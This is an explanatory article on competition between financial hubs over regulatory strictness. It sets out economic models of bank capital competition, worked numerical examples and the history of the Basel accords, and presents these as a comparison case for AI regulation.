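# Competition between financial hubs and the strictness of AI rules

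## What does it mean for jurisdictions to compete over rules?

Regulatory competition happens when countries, states or cities set their rules partly to attract or keep firms that could go elsewhere. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, traces the idea to the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described people choosing among towns by their local policies, roughly as shoppers choose among goods. On this view, their choices push local governments towards better policy. Later writers applied the idea to firms, and to rules on banking, company law, labour, the environment and now artificial intelligence. Many of them were more pessimistic, because if a country can win business by relaxing a rule, its neighbours may relax theirs in response, and all may end up with weaker protection than any of them wanted.

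Financial centres compete more openly than most places. New York, London, Hong Kong and Singapore headed the main ranking of such centres in 2024. Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2024) point out in *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, a Bank of England staff paper, that in all but New York a regulator has a formal duty to promote the centre's competitiveness. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, acquired this duty in 2023 as an objective secondary to the safety of those firms. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has numerical targets for output, productivity and new jobs in finance.

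These hubs are a useful test case for AI rules because their governments have stated in writing that they want to compete, and because researchers have decades of evidence on how banks and regulators behaved. Several of the same governments now also want to attract AI companies. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company that depends on large data centres may find it harder to move than a bank's lending desk.

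### Stringency, arbitrage and mobile firms

Regulatory stringency is the total burden of rules, supervision and enforcement that a jurisdiction puts on a firm. Cañón Salazar and colleagues include how much capital a bank's owners must provide, how much information supervisors demand, which business models they accept, how approvals work and what fees they charge. A regulator can therefore loosen a great deal without changing the headline capital requirement. After the PRA received its new objective, the UK became more lenient about banks' internal risk models, relaxed its approach to branches and removed a cap on bankers' bonuses.

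The usual baseline for judging whether competition has loosened a rule is the closed-economy level, which is the stringency a jurisdiction would choose if no firm could leave or arrive. Competitive deregulation means setting rules below that level to attract mobile firms. In a race to the bottom, rules fall further, to the level preferred by the firms they restrain. That level is usually above zero, because banks do not want to operate in a centre that customers think unsafe.

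Suppose the strictness of AI rules is scored from 0 to 100, banks prefer 20, and a country would choose 60 if banks could not move across its borders. If the country goes down to 50 to attract foreign banks, that is competitive deregulation. If it goes down to 20, that is a race to the bottom. But if it had overreacted to a past scandal and set its rules at 75, a cut to 60 would be neither, even if bankers had lobbied for it and ministers had talked about competitiveness.

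Firms take part in this competition through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving their business or legal home to face lighter rules. This takes more information than one might think. Radaelli (2004), in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, gives the example of corporate tax, where a company learns little from a low rate if the two countries also define profit and enforce their laws differently. Firms also weigh courts, skilled workers, infrastructure and access to customers, so a single looser rule may not be enough to make them move.

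A mobile firm is one that would actually relocate in response to a difference in rules. Many firms say they would, but *Global financial centre and its regulators*, a companion post by the same Bank of England and Warwick economists, notes that banks can bluff and that regulators, unable to tell which threats are real, set one standard for all. This makes competing less attractive, because a regulator that loosens a rule to keep a few mobile banks also loosens it for the many that were never going to leave.

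### What a firm can move

"Moving" covers several quite different acts, which let a firm escape different rules.

| What moves | What the move takes | Rules it can escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal home | Legal paperwork, a board decision and a shareholder vote | Company law of the old home |
| Headquarters | Relocating executives and often their families | Rules tied to where management sits |
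| Staff | Visas, new offices, some resignations | Employment law of the old location |
| A line of business | Licences, systems and specialist staff elsewhere | Supervision of that activity |
| Sales | Giving up the customers | Rules on selling into that market |

Of these, the legal home is by far the easiest for an American company to change. Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, describes how companies usually make this change, called reincorporation. The company sets up a subsidiary in the new state and merges into it, once the board has recommended the merger and holders of a majority of the shares have approved it. Little changes except the governing law. One study that Kahan cites counted 607 reincorporations among public companies between 1995 and 2013.

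The other moves are harder, and may be harder still for AI. Smuha points to talent, capital and energy-intensive infrastructure for storing and processing data, and adds that public debate in many countries is moving towards tighter immigration rules, even as some governments consider changing theirs to attract AI specialists. A firm can also split its operations, for example by keeping its headquarters in London and booking a particular kind of loan in Singapore.

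### Origin-based and market-access rules

An origin-based rule binds a firm because of where it is incorporated or based. American company law is the standard example. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations among a company's shareholders, directors and officers, wherever the company does business. About half of America's public companies are incorporated in Delaware. If a Delaware corporation has its factory, staff and customers in Ohio and its shareholders sue its directors, the court will apply Delaware law. Buccola (2018), in *Opportunism and Internal Affairs*, stresses that the doctrine leaves a company's dealings with outsiders to territorial law. The company in Ohio cannot escape Ohio's factory safety rules by incorporating in Delaware.

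The scope of "internal affairs" is disputed. Many lawyers read the term broadly, according to *Alter Ego And The Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2013), a post on a California law blog, but in 1982 the US Supreme Court confined it to matters between a corporation and its current officers, directors and shareholders. California's 2018 law on the number of women on company boards applied to every public company headquartered in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Contested Edges of Internal Affairs* (2019) treats this as a challenge to the doctrine. The California rule is also origin-based, but it depends on where a company has its headquarters, so to escape it a company would have to move its management, not just reincorporate elsewhere.

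A market-access rule binds anyone who sells into a jurisdiction, wherever they are based. For example, under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, a foreign company that wants European customers has to handle their data as the law requires. A company that moves its head office from Paris to Dubai is still bound by the law unless it stops selling to the EU, a market that Smuha puts at 500 million consumers.

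This difference matters because a country that loosens an origin-based rule becomes more attractive to firms with customers all over the world, while a country that loosens a market-access rule only makes it easier for firms to sell there. Economists who model banking get different results depending on which kind of rule they assume. Cañón Salazar and colleagues contrast a 2006 model, in which banks carry their home country's rules into foreign markets, with a 2024 model, in which banks must meet the capital rules of each country where they lend. The first arrangement favours the laxest home country, while the second limits the race to the bottom.

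### A capital requirement in numbers

Much of the evidence from finance concerns capital requirements, which set the minimum share of its risk-weighted assets that a bank must fund with its owners' money or similar loss-absorbing funds. Capital is a source of funding for a bank's loans, not cash the bank holds in reserve. If a bank lends $100, using $92 from depositors and $8 from shareholders, it has $8 of capital, and the shareholders bear the first $8 of losses.

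"Risk-weighted" means that safer assets count for less. Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of a set of standards agreed among banking supervisors from many countries, a loan to a company without a credit rating normally counts in full, a loan to a top-rated company counts at 20%, and the debt of a top-rated government counts at zero. Take an imaginary bank with $1 billion of assets:

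| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans to unrated companies | $500m | 100% | $500m |
| Loans to top-rated companies | $300m | 20% | $60m |
| Top-rated government bonds | $200m | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $1,000m | | $560m |

The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets the international minimum at 8% of the risk-weighted total, or $44.8 million here. A further 2.5% buffer brings this to $58.8 million.

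Now suppose the bank's home country raises the 8% minimum to 10%. The bank must replace $11.2 million of deposits with money from its owners. If shareholders still expect 10% a year and depositors still accept 3%, the stricter rule costs about $0.8 million a year. For a bank a thousand times larger, the cost is nearly $800 million a year, enough to make a threat to relocate at least worth considering.

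Two countries with the same 8% minimum capital requirement can still differ in how strict they are, because supervisors decide whether a bank may use its own models to calculate risk. In the Basel Committee's worked example, a bank's own calculations give risk-weighted assets of 76, while the standard weights give 140. At 8%, the bank would need capital of about 6 using its own calculations and 11 using the standard weights. The Basel standards narrow this gap with a floor of 72.5% of the standardised figure, but do not close it.

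### "Bottom" and "top"

People who argue about regulatory races often use "top" and "bottom" to mean different things. In banking, "top" usually means stricter. GlobalCapital's trade-press article *What happened to the dream of consistent regulation?* uses the word this way, placing the US, the UK and Switzerland in a race to the top because each wanted tougher rules than other countries would agree to.

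In company law, Kahan defines the bottom of the scale as law that favours managers at the expense of shareholders, and the top as law that maximises the value of the firm. The number of rules is irrelevant, so a state could move towards the top by repealing a statute that makes hostile takeovers harder, if that statute mainly protects managers' jobs and lowers the company's value. The scale also leaves out effects on customers and neighbours, so a race to the top in company law would not show whether the public was safer.

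Some economists use "race to the top" to describe a bad outcome. Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, build a model in which two countries that act separately choose capital requirements higher than would be best for both together. Stricter requirements protect a country's own taxpayers, but they also reduce lending, which hurts consumers in both countries, and draw weaker banks into business in the other country, whose taxpayers bear the risk if those banks fail. In 2011, the European Commission cited the prospect of a race to the top as a reason to stop member states from going beyond the common standard.

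Radaelli argues for dropping the words "top" and "bottom" because people define them by their own values. For one school of tax economists, the top is a government that cannot overtax, and for another it is a government that can still pay for public services. Smuha keeps the words for AI but defines them. At the bottom, governments chasing AI adoption leave people unprotected from its risks, and at the top, people have appropriate protection and still get the benefits. By that definition, a very strict rule that blocked useful systems would not be at the top. Rules can also converge without reaching the top or the bottom. Magnuson argues in *The Race to the Middle* that American states drift towards mainstream rules, partly because companies want regimes they already know and partly because a state with ordinary rules is less likely to face federal intervention.

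### Showing that competition caused a change

A loosened rule is weak evidence of competition. The old rule may have been badly drafted, a new government may dislike regulation in general, or domestic firms with no thought of leaving may have lobbied successfully. Governments also copy one another, sometimes because a foreign rule looks like a good idea. Radaelli cites a large study of global business regulation by Braithwaite and Drahos, which found that this kind of modelling was the most important way rules spread, ahead of economic threats and rewards.

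In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) set two conditions for jurisdictions to be competing over rules. Firms must move in response to regulatory differences, and governments must shape their rules to influence those moves. Their survey of labour, environmental, company and financial regulation found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. Each condition needs its own test, because firms can choose among jurisdictions that make no effort to attract them, and governments can try to attract firms that never come.

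The case for competitive deregulation is strongest when a jurisdiction loosens its rules after a rival does, officials give the rival as a reason, and the loosening is greatest for the activities that can most easily leave. In a speech at the City of London's annual banquet, Woods, who headed the PRA, described fact-finding missions to places like Singapore and said the regulator was "hard-wiring the objective into all of our policy-making". This is strong evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that any particular rule became looser than it would have been in a closed economy, since the PRA might have dropped some of those rules anyway.

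An example of competition making rules stricter would be a jurisdiction that sets stricter rules than its peers and keeps or gains business because of it. Switzerland is a candidate. It set a core capital ratio of 10% for its largest banks, above the international standard and ahead of schedule, and Haufler and Maier report that Swiss banks' share of European lending to the private sector rose from under 4% in 2008 to 6.5% in 2015. But the rise alone doesn't show how much was due to the capital rule and how much to other events in those years, such as the troubles of Switzerland's competitors.

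If competition has no effect, a jurisdiction's rules should not respond when rivals loosen theirs, though they may change with domestic politics, and firms should mostly stay where they are. But firms may also stay put when competition does affect the rules. If competition leads two centres to loosen their rules in step, neither gains an advantage and no bank moves, so counting relocations would miss the effect.

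A better test is to find an event that suddenly made moving easier and examine why rules changed afterwards. The EU's single market provided one through mutual recognition, which lets a firm that meets one member state's rules sell in the others. If competition drives rules, mutual recognition should have led countries to change theirs. Susanne Schmidt, whose work Radaelli summarises, studied insurance and road haulage in France and Germany. Both countries had changed their policies considerably, but she found minimal evidence that competition through mutual recognition was the reason.

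## When does theory predict looser rules, stricter rules or no change?

Economists have tried to answer this question with formal models, mostly of banks. These models can't show what regulators do, but building one requires economists to state the conditions under which competition loosens a rule. Haufler and Maier (2017) found that earlier work on capital standards unanimously predicted that they would be too lax. Newer models give a wider range of answers, and most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions.

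In a Bank of England paper, Cañón Salazar and colleagues model financial centres whose regulators have growth mandates. Their model can produce either looser rules or no change.

### Two regulators and their banks

The model has two countries with one regulator each. A "bank" can be the headquarters of a whole group, a subsidiary or a single line of business. Some banks are tied to one country, perhaps because senior staff won't move their families, or because the taxes and infrastructure there suit them. The rest are mobile and go wherever the rules leave them the most profit, but a regulator can't tell them from tied banks that are bluffing about leaving.

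Each regulator sets the strictness of its rules on a scale from zero, the level banks would choose, to a maximum at which banks never fail. Stricter rules cost banks money and make failure less likely, but each step up the scale reduces the risk by less than the one before.

A regulator values each bank in its country by a formula with two parts:

value of a bank = α × (output from its lending) − (1 − α) × (expected cost of its failure)

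Output here means the combined profits of the bank and the business it lends to, minus the bank's cost of complying with the rules. The expected cost of failure is the probability that the bank fails multiplied by the damage if it does, which includes the cost of winding it up and the harm to the regulator's reputation. The regulator's weight on growth is α, a number between 0 and 1. A regulator with an α of 0 cares only about stability and makes its banks perfectly safe. Even a regulator with an α of 1 sets somewhat stricter rules than banks would like, because failures also destroy output.

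The closed-economy level is the stringency that maximizes this value. It falls as α rises, so a regulator with a stronger growth mandate would set looser rules even if no bank could leave. When banks can move, the regulator maximizes the value per bank multiplied by the number of banks it expects to have. Loosening rules below the closed-economy level reduces the value per bank but may attract more banks.

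### When the stricter regulator gives up the mobile banks

Suppose one regulator puts less weight on growth than the other, so its closed-economy level is stricter. If both regulators set their closed-economy levels, every mobile bank goes to the looser one. The looser regulator then has no reason to change its rules, since it has all the mobile banks at its preferred standard. The stricter regulator can keep its own standard and only its tied banks, or set its rules slightly looser than the other regulator's and attract all the mobile banks. The looser standard would then apply to its tied banks as well.

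These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Of 100 banks, 30 are tied to each country and 40 are mobile. At its closed-economy level, the stricter regulator gains 10 per bank, so it gains 30 × 10 = 300 if it gives up the mobile banks. If it undercuts its rival, it has 70 banks but gains less from each because more of them will fail. Undercutting is better only if the gain per bank at the lower level is more than 300/70, or about 4.3. At a gain of 4, undercutting brings 280, so the regulator does better by giving up the mobile banks. At a gain of 5, it brings 350, so the regulator competes.

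Now suppose 40 banks are tied to each country and only 20 are mobile. A country that gives up gets 400, while one that undercuts has 60 banks in total. Undercutting is therefore worthwhile only if the gain per bank exceeds 400/60, or about 6.7.

| Tied to each country | Mobile | Value of giving up | Gain per bank needed | Outcome at a gain of 4 | Outcome at a gain of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
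| 30 | 40 | 300 | 4.3 | 280: gives up | 350: competes |
| 40 | 20 | 400 | 6.7 | 240: gives up | 300: gives up |

When the stricter regulator gives up competing for mobile banks, competition loosens neither country's rules. Both countries have the rules they would have had if no bank could move, even though every mobile bank has gone to the country with looser rules. The departure of banks therefore doesn't by itself show that regulators are competing to loosen their rules.

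Cañón Salazar and colleagues prove that this outcome is stable exactly when the stricter regulator does better with only its tied banks at its own preferred level than with its tied banks and all the mobile ones at its rival's level. The condition is easier to meet when few banks are mobile. It is also easier to meet when the two regulators' mandates are far apart, because a regulator with a very growth-focused rival would have to lower its standards a long way to beat it.

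### When both regulators compete

If undercutting is worthwhile, no fixed pair of rules is stable. In the illustration with 40 mobile banks and a gain of 5, the stricter regulator undercuts the looser one, which loses 40 banks and undercuts in return. This continues until the stricter regulator would gain only 4.3 per bank by undercutting again. It would then do just as well at its closed-economy level, so it returns there. The looser regulator no longer has a reason to keep its rules so loose and tightens them to the level it prefers, which makes undercutting attractive again.

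Economists model this with a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each regulator chooses at random from a range of levels, with probabilities that leave the other unable to gain by changing its own behaviour. The randomness represents guesswork and is not a literal description of how regulators decide. In the model, they make their offers to banks in private, so each has to guess what its rival is offering.

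The range has the same floor for both regulators. Each sets either its own closed-economy level or a level between this floor and the looser regulator's closed-economy level. Neither chooses a level between the two closed-economy levels, because rules there would be looser than the stricter regulator prefers but still too strict to attract any mobile banks.

The looser regulator's probabilities must leave the stricter regulator indifferent between undercutting it and giving up. Suppose the stricter regulator sets its rules just below the looser regulator's closed-economy level, where it gains 5 per bank. It wins the 40 mobile banks only if the looser regulator has stayed at that level, which happens with probability p. Giving up is worth 300, so (30 + 40p) × 5 = 300 and p = 0.75. In this example, the looser regulator therefore keeps its closed-economy rules three times in four and otherwise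 goes lower. When it goes lower, it tends to choose levels near the floor, and the paper's simulations show the same pattern.

Competition of this kind leaves the stricter regulator no worse off than if it had given up. The looser regulator is worse off, because it has to set weaker rules than it would like in order to keep banks it would otherwise have won without loosening further. The model leaves out harm abroad, since each regulator counts only bank failures in its own country. If a bank failure in one centre damages the other, the outcome in which the regulators don't compete and all the mobile banks go to the looser country may be much more harmful than it appears in the model.

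### Why the rules stop short of the bottom

In the model, competition may stop short of a full race to the bottom, which would take rules down to zero on the scale. The stricter regulator sets the floor, because it will not go below the level at which winning every mobile bank is worth the same to it as keeping only its tied ones. In the illustration, a bank is worth 4.3 to it at that level. At zero, where failure is most likely, a bank may be worth less than that, or even less than nothing if failures do enough damage. Even winning every mobile bank would then not persuade the stricter regulator to go that far, and the looser one has no need to go lower than its rival will.

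The paper's introduction states this result without conditions, but the derivation requires either that failures do enough damage or that the stricter regulator is not too focused on growth. With the parameter values that Cañón Salazar and colleagues use in their simulations, a weight on growth below about 0.76 is enough. Thanassoulis, a co-author, writes in an article for Warwick Business School that a race to the bottom follows if regulators think a bank failure would do little damage. The floor depends on the damage that regulators expect, so a regulator that underestimates the damage from a crisis will loosen its rules further than its own country's interests justify.

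The floor also falls when more banks become mobile. In the illustration, when the number of mobile banks rises from 20 to 40, the lowest gain per bank at which the stricter regulator will still compete drops from 6.7 to 4.3. The looser regulator then sets looser rules on average. The effect on the stricter regulator's average is unclear, because it has more banks to win but also faces a more aggressive rival. Taxes, labour law and schools can therefore influence bank regulation in other countries, since they affect how many banks would consider leaving.

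### What a stronger growth mandate does

In the paper, when a government tells its regulator to care more about growth, the effect depends on whether that regulator was already the looser of the two regulators.

If the looser regulator gets the stronger mandate, its closed-economy level falls, and the stricter regulator has to go lower than before to undercut it. In the illustration, suppose the gain per bank from undercutting drops from 5 to 4.5. The same calculation gives a p of 0.92, so the looser regulator now keeps its preferred rules more than nine times in ten. If the gain drops to 4, the stricter regulator stops competing. The floor does not move, because it depends only on the stricter regulator's mandate.

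If the stricter regulator gets the stronger growth mandate, it becomes more willing to accept less safety to attract banks. Suppose it had been gaining 10 per bank at its own level, where it keeps 30 banks, and would have gained 4 per bank by undercutting, which would bring it 70. Giving up the mobile banks was then the better choice, at 300 against 280. More weight on growth raises both gains, but it raises the gain from undercutting more, because the extra failures now count for less. If the gains become 11 and 5.5, giving up is worth 330 and undercutting 385, so the regulator now competes for the mobile banks. The floor falls, and the looser regulator, which had been getting those banks without competition, loosens its rules too.

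In the Warwick Business School article, Thanassoulis applies this to London, supposing that it started out more growth-focused than the EU but less so than Hong Kong. A stronger mandate for London would then lead to stricter rules for banks whose only options were London and the EU, because the EU would compete less for them. Rules would loosen for banks that could choose between London and Hong Kong.

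The favorable result in the first case is partly a matter of definition. Competitive deregulation is measured against the closed-economy level, and a stronger mandate lowers that level for the regulator that receives it. Banks tied to the looser country do face looser rules, but because of the mandate rather than competition. In the simulations, the expected stringency for mobile banks rises slightly and then falls as the looser regulator becomes more growth-focused. Cañón Salazar and colleagues describe it as fairly stable.

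### Which regulators care most about growth?

Applying the theory requires knowing which regulators are looser, and the wording of their mandates gives a first indication. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has an objective to develop Singapore into an internationally competitive financial centre. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority lists helping to maintain Hong Kong's status as an international financial centre among its key functions, and its annual report has a chapter on the subject. The PRA, the British supervisor, must support competitiveness and growth over the medium to long term, but only in ways that fit with relevant international standards and with the safety of the firms it supervises. The model's formula is a simple weighted average, so it does not capture a mandate that ranks growth below safety.

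Nobody can observe α directly, so Cañón Salazar and colleagues counted words in the 2013 to 2023 annual reports of regulators in Singapore and Hong Kong, the PRA, the US Federal Reserve Board and the European Banking Authority, leaving out statistical tables and sections on monetary policy. They picked two lists from the 1,000 most common words, one connected with growth (such as "competitiveness", "fintech" and "employment") and one with stability (such as "risk", "supervision" and "resilience"). Their measure is the ratio of the two counts, scaled so that the EU's figure for 2013 equals 1.

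Singapore scored highest for most of the decade, followed by Hong Kong. The UK and EU scores stayed roughly level, and the UK's rose in 2023, when the PRA received its new objective. The American score was in the middle. On this evidence, the UK looks like the stricter regulator when it competes with Singapore or Hong Kong. Theory predicts that a stronger mandate loosens rules on both sides in this case.

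The paper calls its measure crude. Singapore's report shrank from 144 pages to 85 between 2015 and 2016, then became a slide pack, then a set of web pages, and these changes affected only the count of stability words. The word lists are also debatable. "Competent" is on the growth list, yet EU documents routinely call national supervisors "competent authorities", which probably raises the EU's score for reasons unrelated to growth. "Capital" is on the stability list, but a report that promotes a city's capital markets will use it often. Above all, an annual report shows how a regulator wants to appear, which may differ from how it treats a bank that is threatening to leave. The rise in the UK score in 2023 shows that the PRA wrote more about growth after Parliament told it to, but not how much its supervision changed.

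### Models that predict undercutting

In the Bank of England model, a bank follows the rules of the country it chooses, whereas in older models banks keep their home rules when they lend abroad. In Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006), *Competition among regulators and credit market integration*, each country has a bank that lends in both countries under its own regulator's capital requirement. If one regulator cuts its requirement from, say, 10% to 8%, its bank can fund loans more cheaply than its rival and takes market share in both countries. The other regulator has the same incentive, so both end up with lower standards than they would have chosen together.

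*The Cross-border Effects of Bank Capital Regulation* (Bahaj and Malherbe, 2021) explains a further mechanism in the model. Tighter requirements in one country restrict competition and raise the profits of all banks, including foreign ones. A more profitable bank has more to lose, so it monitors its borrowers more carefully. Part of the benefit of a strict rule therefore goes to the neighbouring country, and a regulator that ignores that part will set its requirements too low.

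The result depends on the assumptions that banks follow their home country's rules abroad and that regulators care about the profits of the banks they supervise. *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), an earlier version of the work, found that the problem grows as financial markets become more integrated. A common regulator can solve it, but only by applying the same standards to countries that may need different ones. The model therefore predicts that countries with similar banking systems are the most likely to agree to a common regulator.

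Sinn (2003), *Risktaking, Limited Liability, and the Competition of Bank Regulators*, gives another reason to expect undercutting. In the model, banks borrow by selling bonds to people who cannot judge how risky any particular bank is. A safe bank can't prove that it is safe, so it pays the same interest as a reckless one, and all banks take too much risk. A government would normally step in to protect the bondholders. But when many of them live abroad, much of the benefit goes to foreigners while domestic banks bear the cost, so the government regulates too little. Sinn notes that the share of foreigners among German banks' lenders doubled between 1980 and 1996. The result depends on lenders' ignorance, because lenders who could tell a safe bank or a well-regulated country from a risky one would charge the risky one more, and weak rules would stop being an advantage. The model also leaves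 out deposit insurance, which gives a government a strong domestic reason to care about bank failures.

In Acharya's 2003 model, regulators choose a bailout policy for insolvent banks as well as a capital requirement, and they again set standards that are too low. Suppose two countries agree on an 8% requirement, but one closes insolvent banks promptly while the other keeps them going with public money. Shareholders in the lenient country can take bigger risks with the same 8%, because the state will bear more of the losses. Bahaj and Malherbe summarise the lesson as being that discretion over failing banks can undermine the benefit of coordinating capital rules. The result depends on the assumption that countries coordinate capital policy but each still sets its own closure policy.

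### When a low requirement is a good sign

All the models so far treat regulators as equally competent, but in Morrison and White's *Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation* (2008), some regulators are better than others at telling sound banks from weak ones. Capital requirements are a substitute for this skill, so a regulator who is good at screening can require less capital than one who is bad at it.

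Sound banks prefer the skilled regulator, who offers a better reputation and a lower requirement. The skilled regulator's country therefore attracts the best banks, and the other country is left with a smaller and weaker banking sector. Neither country has cut standards to attract banks, but the figures would look as if one had, because the banks have gone to the country with the lower requirement.

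A common standard stops the cherry-picking, but it has to suit the weaker regulator, which wastes the better one's ability. Morrison and White find that a common standard is worth having when the regulators' abilities are similar, because the countries then lose little by adopting a standard that suits the weaker one. When abilities differ widely, the countries do better with separate rules. Letting banks hold licences in several countries reduces the problem, because cherry-picking then harms only the local banks that fail to get a second licence.

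### Models in which rules can end up too strict

Bahaj and Malherbe model reciprocity, the supervisors' term for applying each country's capital requirement to all loans made there, whichever country the bank comes from. Reciprocity removes the advantage that drives the Dell'Ariccia and Marquez result, because a bank with a lenient home regulator no longer lends on better terms abroad. Countries compete instead for bank equity, the money that shareholders put in, which is scarce and moves to wherever it earns the highest return.

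A higher capital requirement can attract equity from abroad. The same amount of equity then supports fewer loans. Because loans are scarcer, banks can charge more for them, much as if they had agreed to restrict lending. Up to a certain point, the return on equity rises and equity flows in. Beyond that point, the loss of lending outweighs the higher margins, and equity flows out.

Whether countries end up too strict or too lax depends on which side of this turning point they would be on if they cooperated. Below it, each country can gain equity at its neighbour's expense by raising its requirement, so rules end up stricter than the two would choose together. Above it, each gains by cutting its requirement, so rules end up looser than that.

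A simplified version of the model has a formula for when competing countries switch between setting capital requirements too low and too high. Suppose that loans return nothing one time in ten, and that the parameter for how slowly the returns to lending diminish is 0.75, as in Bahaj and Malherbe's simulations. Countries then set requirements too low if each dollar needed to repay depositors of failed banks causes more than $2 of further damage to the economy, and too high if it causes less. If loans return nothing one time in five, the threshold falls to about 33 cents, so undercutting is much more likely. Bahaj and Malherbe therefore expect countries to set the adjustable part of their requirements too high in normal times and too low in a crisis, when equity is scarce and failures are more likely.

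They also show that the outcome depends heavily on what regulators want. Their main model assumes that regulators care about national output and the cost of bank failures. If regulators instead weigh only bank shareholders' income against stability, the result is always a race to the bottom.

Regulators' goals are also central to Haufler and Maier's model, which aims to explain why some countries had set capital requirements above the international minimum. In the model, a good bank makes a business's project more likely to succeed, but businesses can't tell good banks from bad ones. A higher capital requirement drives the worst banks out of the market, so businesses will pay more for a loan from the stricter country. A modest requirement can therefore raise the total profits of a country's banks, even though it raises every bank's costs.

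A government that acts alone goes past that point to protect its own taxpayers, who insure the deposits, at the expense of consumers and taxpayers in the neighbouring country. The neighbour's banks gain because they face less competition and can charge more for loans. But its consumers lose slightly more than its banks gain, because output also falls when weak banks leave the stricter country, and that part of the fall doesn't benefit the neighbour's banks. So if governments give consumers the same weight as bank profits, the neighbour is worse off overall even before counting its taxpayers' losses, and requirements end up too strict.

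In this model, business shifts because one country's banking sector shrinks and the other's grows, not because banks relocate. A country also has less reason to want the extra business than in most models of competition, because a bank that expands brings expected losses for the deposit insurance fund. In models of tax competition, a company that arrives brings revenue. Haufler and Maier concede that a tax on bank profits would change their result, though they doubt that such taxes cover the cost of bailouts. Their conclusion fits a country that worries about paying for failed banks better than it fits a hub that earns much of its income from financial firms.

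### Where the models disagree

Five conditions account for most of the differences.

- Whose rules apply abroad. If banks carry their home rules into other markets, the laxer regulator gives its banks an advantage and countries undercut each other. If every lender must meet local rules, that advantage disappears and requirements can end up too strict.
- What regulators count. Concern for bank profits or growth tends to push rules down. Regulators who also count taxpayers and borrowers may go higher than they would if they cooperated.
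- How many firms can really move, and how different the regulators are. With few mobile banks or very different mandates, the stricter regulator gives up the contest and competition changes nothing. With many mobile banks and similar mandates, both loosen.
- What customers and firms can see. If lenders and borrowers can't tell safe countries from risky ones, a strict regulator gets no credit for its strictness. If they can, strict rules may attract business, and so may a regulator known for skill.
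- How costly failure is. In the Bank of England model, costly failures stop regulators from loosening very far. In the model of Bahaj and Malherbe, they make undercutting more likely, because cooperating countries would then want requirements so high that each could attract equity by setting a lower one. The two results use different yardsticks, the first measuring the distance from the banks' preferred level and the second the distance from what the countries would agree on together.

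## Did the Basel accords stop countries from undercutting each other on bank capital?

The Basel accords are agreements among banking supervisors on the minimum capital that international banks must have. A common minimum is the obvious remedy for the problem in Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, where each regulator cuts its requirement to help its own banks win business abroad. The Basel Committee, which writes the accords, agreed on the first in 1988, the second in 2004 and the third in 2010. Governments are still arguing about the final changes to the third, which the committee agreed on in 2017.

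### How the 1988 accord came about

The first accord grew out of the Latin American debt crisis. The nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. A loss of about 70% on those loans would have wiped out their capital.

The US government wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend to the debtor countries so that they could keep paying the banks. The IMF needed 47% more money, including $8.4 billion from the United States. Congress agreed to pay but demanded higher capital requirements for the banks in return. The banks objected that they already faced tough competition from foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones, partly because of differences in capital rules. Congress then tied the higher requirements at home to an international agreement.

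American officials first struck a deal on bank capital with the Bank of England in January 1987. Any large international bank needed access to New York and London, which gave Japan and others a strong reason to join. The Group of Ten, a club of large industrial economies, agreed on standards late that year, and more than 100 countries later adopted them.

Oatley, a political scientist, concludes that governments were mainly trying to avoid a fight with their own banks, and that national rules could handle any new problems created by international finance. Models of undercutting imply that they couldn't. On either view, fear of foreign competition blocked a stricter American rule until the agreement made one politically possible.

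The accord required banks to fund at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets with capital. Loans to governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a risk weight of zero, while loans to banks in those countries were weighted at 20%, mortgages at 50% and most other loans at 100%. A working group of the Basel Committee later reported that the average capital ratio at large Group of Ten banks rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though pressure from investors may have caused some of the increase.

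The simple weights also let banks get around the rule without moving anything to another country. A $100 loan to a top-rated company and a $100 loan to a heavily indebted start-up each needed $8 of capital, so a bank could earn more interest on the same capital by lending to the start-up. Banks also packaged their best loans into securities, which took those loans off the balance sheet and left the weaker ones on it. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that such securities came to more than 25% of the total assets of America's ten largest banks.

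### Basel II and the banks' own models

Basel II was meant to fix the crude weights by letting large banks estimate the risk of each loan themselves, with their supervisor's approval. Competition shaped the negotiations. Oatley, writing while they were under way, describes German officials delaying the draft to protect advantages that the first accord gave German banks. European governments also complained that American banks, which had more experience rating their own borrowers, would gain from the change.

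Under the new approach, a bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a risk weight. The table uses the committee's standard assumptions for a company loan: the bank loses 45% of the money in a default, and the loan has two and a half years to run.

| Bank's estimate of default risk | Risk weight | Capital needed per $100 lent |
| --- | --- | --- |
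| 0.03% | 14% | $1.16 |
| 0.1% | 30% | $2.37 |
| 0.5% | 70% | $5.57 |
| 1% | 92% | $7.39 |
| 5% | 150% | $11.99 |

A bank that estimates a borrower's risk of default at 0.1% instead of 0.5% needs less than half as much capital for the same loan. Good borrowers default so rarely that a supervisor may need many years of data to tell which estimate is right. A regulator could therefore help its banks by approving optimistic models, and foreign supervisors would find it hard to prove that it had done so.

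### What Basel III raised

In the 2008 crisis, many banks turned out to have too little capital of the kind that absorbs losses while a bank is still operating. Basel III left the total minimum at 8% but required more of it to be common equity, meaning money from ordinary shareholders and profits the bank has kept. It also added several layers of capital on top of the 8%.

| Requirement | Basel II | Basel III |
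| --- | --- | --- |
| Common equity | 2% | 4.5% |
| Tier 1 capital (common equity plus some instruments that absorb losses before a bank fails) | 4% | 6% |
| Total capital | 8% | 8% |
| Conservation buffer, in common equity | None | 2.5% |
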